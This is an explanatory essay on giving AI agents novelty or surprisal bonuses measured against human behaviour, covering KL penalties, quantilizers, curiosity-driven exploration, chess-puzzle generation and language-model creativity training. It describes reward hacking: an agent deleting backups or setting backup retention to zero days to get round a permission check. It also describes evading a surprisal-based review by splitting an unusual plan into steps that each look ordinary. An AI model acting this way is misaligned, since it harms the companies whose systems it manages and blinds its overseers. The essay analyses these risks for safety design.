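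However, an agent can collect a capped bonus many times. A bonus of 0.8 per step adds up to 80 over 100 steps, which again outweighs most penalties. The developer therefore has to cap the total bonus for the whole task or treat the agent's plan as a single action.

A value threshold limits the bonus to actions above a minimum value. If the minimum is 1, the redesign scores highest at every λ. The threshold works only if the developer measures value correctly. If she counts only the money saved, deleting the backups has a value of 1.6, passes the threshold and scores higher than the redesign at every λ. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, warns that a search over a large and rich enough space is bound to contain some strategies that work against the searcher. A novelty bonus directs the search to rare actions, where errors in the measure of value are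 hardest to notice.

Permission checks make some actions impossible. If the agent can't delete backups without an engineer's approval, raising λ won't change that. But the agent may reach the same result by a permitted route, such as changing a setting so that the system keeps backups for zero days. A novelty bonus favours actions that nobody has thought to forbid, because companies often write such rules after someone has caused an accident, and the rules therefore tend to cover what people have already done.

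### Penalising distance from people instead

Many developers do the opposite and penalise a system for moving away from a reference policy. With the human baseline q as the reference, the agent maximises

Σ p(a) × value(a) − β × KL(p, q)

where KL(p, q) is the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the human baseline, here in nats, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence equals the agent's average surprisal minus its own entropy. The penalty therefore amounts to a negative novelty bonus plus a reward for varied behaviour, so the best policy now keeps some variety.

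At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. This means that the quantity

value(a) − β × ln[p(a)/q(a)]

must be the same for every action. Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = q(a) × exp(value(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action starts from its human probability, and an exponential of its value moves it up or down.

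At β = 0.5, the agent deletes the backups about once in 150 million tasks, compared with once in 1,000 for the engineers. But how often it chooses the redesign rises only from 0.1% to 0.3%. The redesign is worth 0.5 more than switching off idle servers, which multiplies the odds of choosing it over that option by 2.7, from a starting point of 1 to 600. The average value per task rises from 0.945 to 0.960, while always choosing the redesign would give 1.5.

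A smaller β makes the agent more inventive and more sensitive to mistakes in the measure of value. The last column of the table assumes that the developer counts only the money saved and so gives the deletion a value of 1.6.

| β | Redesigns, if values are correct | Deletions, if their value is wrongly set at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 88% |

Every setting in this table that gives frequent redesigns also gives frequent deletions when the measure is wrong. An action with zero probability under the human baseline still has zero probability at every β, so this agent could never make a discovery that has no human precedent.

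### Quantilizers and the limit on expected harm

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more direct limit. The abstract of her paper, printed in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, ranks actions by measured value, keeps the best share t of a reference distribution, and picks at random from that share. With the human baseline as the reference and t = 10%, it acts like a person whose choice is among the best tenth of human choices.

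Keeping a share t of the distribution can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/t:

p(a) ≤ q(a)/t

Now let h(a) be the harm of an action that the measure of value leaves out, with h(a) never below zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over the actions gives

average hidden harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/t) × average hidden harm of people

The developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

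Suppose again that the measure counts only the money saved. It then overrates deleting the backups by 6.6, and this error is the deletion's hidden harm. Engineers delete backups in 0.1% of cases, so their average hidden harm is 0.0066 per task. The tenth of their choices that ranks highest on the measure consists of all the deletions, all the redesigns and some of the decisions to switch off idle servers. The quantilizer therefore deletes the backups in 1% of tasks, for an average hidden harm of 0.066, exactly ten times the human level. An agent that maximised the same measure would delete them every time and cause 1,000 times the human level of harm.

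Rewarding surprisal encourages an agent to weaken this bound. If the agent always takes an action with a surprisal of s bits, which people take with probability 2⁻ˢ, the limit on its hidden harm is 2ˢ times the human average. Each extra bit doubles the limit, which is 1,000 times the human average at 9.97 bits and about a million times at 20 bits. The limit is a worst case, and the redesign itself does no harm.

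*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that the possible loss has no limit if an agent takes an action that never occurs in the human demonstrations. These actions have infinite surprisal, so an uncapped bonus would rank them first.

Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on what the measure of value leaves out. It holds if the hidden part is mostly harm and hidden benefits have an upper limit. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only imitating people has a guarantee. People's average hidden harm could then be low because large benefits offset large harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

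Carey tested quantilizers on human play in three simple games where the measured reward differed from the real goal. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the measured reward was for being far to the right. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored well on the measured reward and badly on the real goal in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on the real goal.

The strictest quantilizer, which kept the best 1% of human play, did much better than plain imitation in one game. No other quantilizer did, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Each setting had five runs, and the best result came from a game where the guarantee does not apply. The experiments suggest that staying near human behaviour protects against a bad measure, but they give little evidence that quantilizers find better solutions than people do.

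Using a quantilizer also requires the developer to choose t and to estimate how much hidden harm people cause, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to do either. Errors in the human baseline weaken the bound. If the model gives an action ten times its true human probability, the quantilizer may take it ten times as often as the bound should allow.

A developer can combine the two designs by ranking actions on value plus a novelty bonus, then picking from the top share. The bound still holds because it doesn't depend on the ranking. With λ = 0.2 and t = 10%, this agent would redesign the nightly job in 1% of tasks and rename the servers in 0.1%. But it would move work to a cheaper region in 98% of tasks, so its average value would drop to 0.81, below the engineers' 0.945.

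### Surprising events and the pull of noise

Most experiments that reward surprise base the reward on the probability of events in the agent's surroundings rather than the probability that a person would act as the agent did. They still show how rewarding surprise affects what an agent learns to do.

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on tasks where the reward comes only after a long series of correct movements. The agent learned a model to predict the result of each action, and received a bonus equal to the surprisal of the actual result under that model. Without a bonus, the median score was zero on all the robot tasks. With the surprisal bonus, the agents did well on them, although one task turned out not to need surprise.

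The researchers also tried a bonus from an untrained prediction model, and it failed on most tasks. A trained model's bonus seems to work because it fades for familiar events, which leads the agent to seek new ones. A human baseline doesn't learn from the agent, so its bonus never fades. The developer has to reduce λ manually, for example by setting it to zero for the last part of training.

Achiam and Sastry adjusted the size of the bonus every round to keep its average within a fixed limit. A novelty bonus could use the same rule, but the rule wouldn't limit the bonus for a single action. In a batch of ordinary choices about a computing bill, one choice to rename the servers would earn about ten times the average bonus.

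A known weakness of their method is that once the agent's model is accurate, only truly random events remain surprising, so the agent has a reason to seek out noise. Achiam and Sastry argue that this may not matter if the agent finds the real reward first. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues showed that it can matter, using an agent rewarded for events it predicted badly. When they added a television to its maze that showed random images and let the agent change the channel, it learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

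Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a similar result for a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring. The agent starts the machine in one of two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches the display off. The other keeps the display on, and each button press produces random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. If the agent's reward is the surprisal of what it sees under its own forecast, every optimal policy keeps the display on, which teaches the agent nothing. The proof covers agents that maximise the reward perfectly, so it doesn't show how quickly a real agent would learn to do this.

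Viteri and colleagues also show that some rewards for changes in belief, which are close to Bayesian surprise, avoid the problem when the agent considers a finite number of possible worlds and counts early and late learning equally.

Surprisal under a human baseline has its own form of noise, from the agent's choices. Picking one of 250 identical servers adds 8 bits of surprisal, or a bonus of 0.8 at λ = 0.1. An agent that moves a test to another server every minute could collect this bonus repeatedly, while the redesign is worth only 0.5 more than switching off idle servers. Rewarding residual information, or surprisal minus entropy, would reduce the bonus for these picks to zero.

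*SMiRL* (2019) reverses the sign and rewards an agent for low surprise, measured by a model of what the agent itself has already experienced. In a quiet room, the easiest way to earn this reward is to do nothing, but the method is meant for unstable environments, where the agent has to act to keep things predictable. In Tetris, for example, it has to keep clearing rows to keep the screen the same. An agent can make its world predictable without acting like a human, so rewarding low surprise doesn't necessarily keep it close to the human baseline.

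### Using surprisal without changing the goal

In the Delightful Policy Gradient, Osband uses surprisal under the agent's own current policy to change how strongly it learns from each attempt, and leaves the reward as it is. Let the advantage of an action be the amount by which its result beat expectations. The method multiplies each learning step by

1 / (1 + exp(−advantage × surprisal))

with surprisal in nats. Suppose the agent takes an action to which it gave a probability of 0.001. If the advantage is 0.5, the factor is 0.97, and if it is −0.5, the factor is 0.03. For an action with a probability of 0.6, the two factors are 0.56 and 0.44. The agent therefore learns a lot from rare successes and almost nothing from rare failures. A policy that is already optimal stays optimal, since its actions have no advantage left to learn from.

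Osband tested the method on handwritten digits, telling the system only whether each guess was right. The method closed about half the gap between ordinary reinforcement learning and training on the correct labels. Versions that added advantage and surprisal instead of multiplying them did worse. On 28 simulated control tasks, with three runs each, the method was never the worst of those compared. It is still unclear how well the method transfers to training large language models.

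This use of surprisal is safer than a bonus because an action gets no reward just for being rare. The usual novelty bonuses lack this protection. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that two common ones may change which policy is best.

The Delightful Policy Gradient also doesn't make an agent unusual by human standards. Most engineers switch off idle servers, and if the agent rarely does this but finds that it works, the method helps it learn to do the same. The method doesn't protect against a mismeasured value either. If the agent deletes the backups, which it rarely does, and this looks like a success, it will learn from the deletion at nearly full strength.

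### Chess puzzles and their safeguards

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a model to invent chess positions with a surprising solution. They measured surprise by how deeply the engine Stockfish has to search before it finds the best move, with a small deduction if the move captures a valuable piece. They used a shallow search as a stand-in for human intuition, and the measure contains no human move probabilities.

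A position earned a reward of 1 if it had a single clear solution and its surprise passed a threshold. Other legal positions earned 0, and illegal ones earned −2. With only this reward, the model soon produced the same puzzle over and over, as the algebra predicts for a fixed reward. Adding a reward for entropy did not prevent this. The model also added extra pieces, such as a third black knight, and found positions that were hard for the engine only because of something dull, such as a series of pointless checks by the defender.

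Feng and colleagues added several safeguards:

- a KL penalty for moving away from the model they had trained on ordinary puzzles
- real puzzles of high quality mixed into the training
- no reward for a position with more pieces of any kind than a game starts with
- no reward for a position too similar to others in the same batch or in earlier ones
- no reward for a position that the model found too predictable

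With these safeguards in place, the share of positions that met both standards rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the puzzle collection used for training. The puzzles also became more varied during training. The safeguards reduced the problems but didn't remove them, and the researchers conclude that a high reward doesn't guarantee that people will find a puzzle creative.

Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3.

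| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by people from computer-generated puzzles | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Highest-scoring puzzles from the trained model | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Puzzles from games on Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

For the first row, the researchers sorted puzzles by theme and by the surprise measure, and experienced players then chose a few from the top 50. Their choices rated higher than the puzzles picked by the measure alone, most clearly for fun. Human selection may not explain the whole difference, because the puzzles in the first row were generated by several methods. The sample was also small, with ten puzzles per source.

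Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, used a similar reward in a model that lets the user choose the theme. A legal position earned a bonus for surprise only if it passed every filter, including those for a single solution and the right theme. Raising surprise and quality together proved hard. One trained version raised the share of surprising positions among those with a single solution from 0.93% to 2.23%, but lowered the share of all positions that had a single solution from 43.7% to 38.0%. Another version raised the single-solution share to 66.2% but lowered the surprising share to 0.36%.

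### Surprise in the training of language models

In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) trained language models on pairs of human answers to creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for an object. Judges had rated one answer in each pair as more creative. Training made the models more likely to give that answer, and gave more weight to pairs in which it was more surprising. The researchers measured surprise using the probabilities from another language model, Gemma 2. Google had trained the version they used to follow instructions, so it is probably a worse model of people than the base version.

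In this design, the model learns more from human answers that are both unusual and well rated, which works like a value threshold. It is not rewarded for strange outputs of its own. The trained models gave more surprising answers without much loss of quality, and adding a separate signal for quality made the answers less surprising again. People also tended to prefer the trained models' answers, but there were only about 16 comparisons for each of the 20 pairs of models, or 320 in total.

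Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless prompts, but they didn't measure the effect. The surprise weighting may have contributed, but the training data included tests that ask people for malicious ideas, and the data alone could explain it.

In later work on reasoning, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model suggest hypotheses about 70% less often and abandon a failing approach about 80% less often. They then added a bonus for solutions that a frozen copy of the model, saved before reinforcement learning, would have been unlikely to write, but only if the solutions were correct.

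After training with the bonus, the model solved 36 of 100 hard problems when given 32 attempts at each, compared with 29 after training without it. The difference of 7 problems could partly be luck, but the model also went back to suggesting hypotheses and changing course, as the researchers had intended.

Other methods set similar limits. *XRPO* (2025) gives extra weight to unusual answers only if they earn full reward, and measures how unusual they are by their probability under the current model. For questions whose correct answers are unknown, *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bonus to answers that few of the model's own attempts reach. It shrinks the bonus when the model is uncertain, to avoid rewarding random errors.

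As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained an agent to increase the surprisal of its actions under a human baseline. The closest experiments are the quantilizer tests, which used human behaviour as a limit, and the work on creative answers, which used human writing but took its probabilities from a language model. The predictions for the computing-bill agent are therefore based on algebra and on experiments with other kinds of surprise.

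### Training on the score or using it for review

The main argument for a bonus is that imitation misses good options. An agent that starts as a copy of the engineers tries the redesign once in 1,000 tasks. After 500 tasks, it has a 61% chance of never having tried the redesign, and by then training may have led it to switch off idle servers almost every time.

A surprisal bonus can reward an action only after the agent has taken it. But it can keep the agent from settling on one approach too early, and rewarding the rare actions it does take may make similar, untried ones more likely. The bonus can also keep the agent practising an approach that works only after several attempts.

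This argument is convincing when mistakes do little harm and checks are reliable. A bad chess puzzle harms no one, and a program can verify a mathematical answer. In such cases, the developer can use a capped bonus in a simulation, restrict it to results that pass the checks, and remove it before the end of training. The argument is much weaker for an agent that works on a company's live systems, where one deletion during training can do lasting damage.

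The alternative is to leave the score out of training and use it to decide which actions a person should review before the agent carries them out. Suppose an agent behaves like the engineers and faces 10,000 tasks. With a threshold of 9 bits, the reviewer would expect to see 21 actions: ten redesigns, ten deletions and one renaming of the servers. She could approve the redesigns and stop the deletions. A random sample of 21 tasks would have about a 2% chance of including a deletion.

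The score doesn't distinguish the redesign from the deletion, but that isn't a problem here because the reviewer can. Lowering the threshold to 3 bits would also send her every move to a cheaper region and raise her workload to about 1,000 actions. She would still need to set it somewhat below 9 bits, because if the baseline gave deletions four times their true probability, they would score only 7.97 bits and go unreviewed.

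Reviewing actions by surprisal also misses harmful ones that people often take. If 30% of engineers share passwords, password sharing by the agent will score only 1.74 bits, so nobody will review it. The company needs separate checks for known dangers, however common they are.

The developer should also avoid training the agent on the results of the review. If every flagged action lowers the reward, the agent can learn to keep its surprisal low, for example by splitting an unusual plan into steps that each look ordinary. The reviewer would then see fewer flags even if the agent did just as much harm. The developer can guard against this by scoring whole plans and checking a random sample of unflagged actions.
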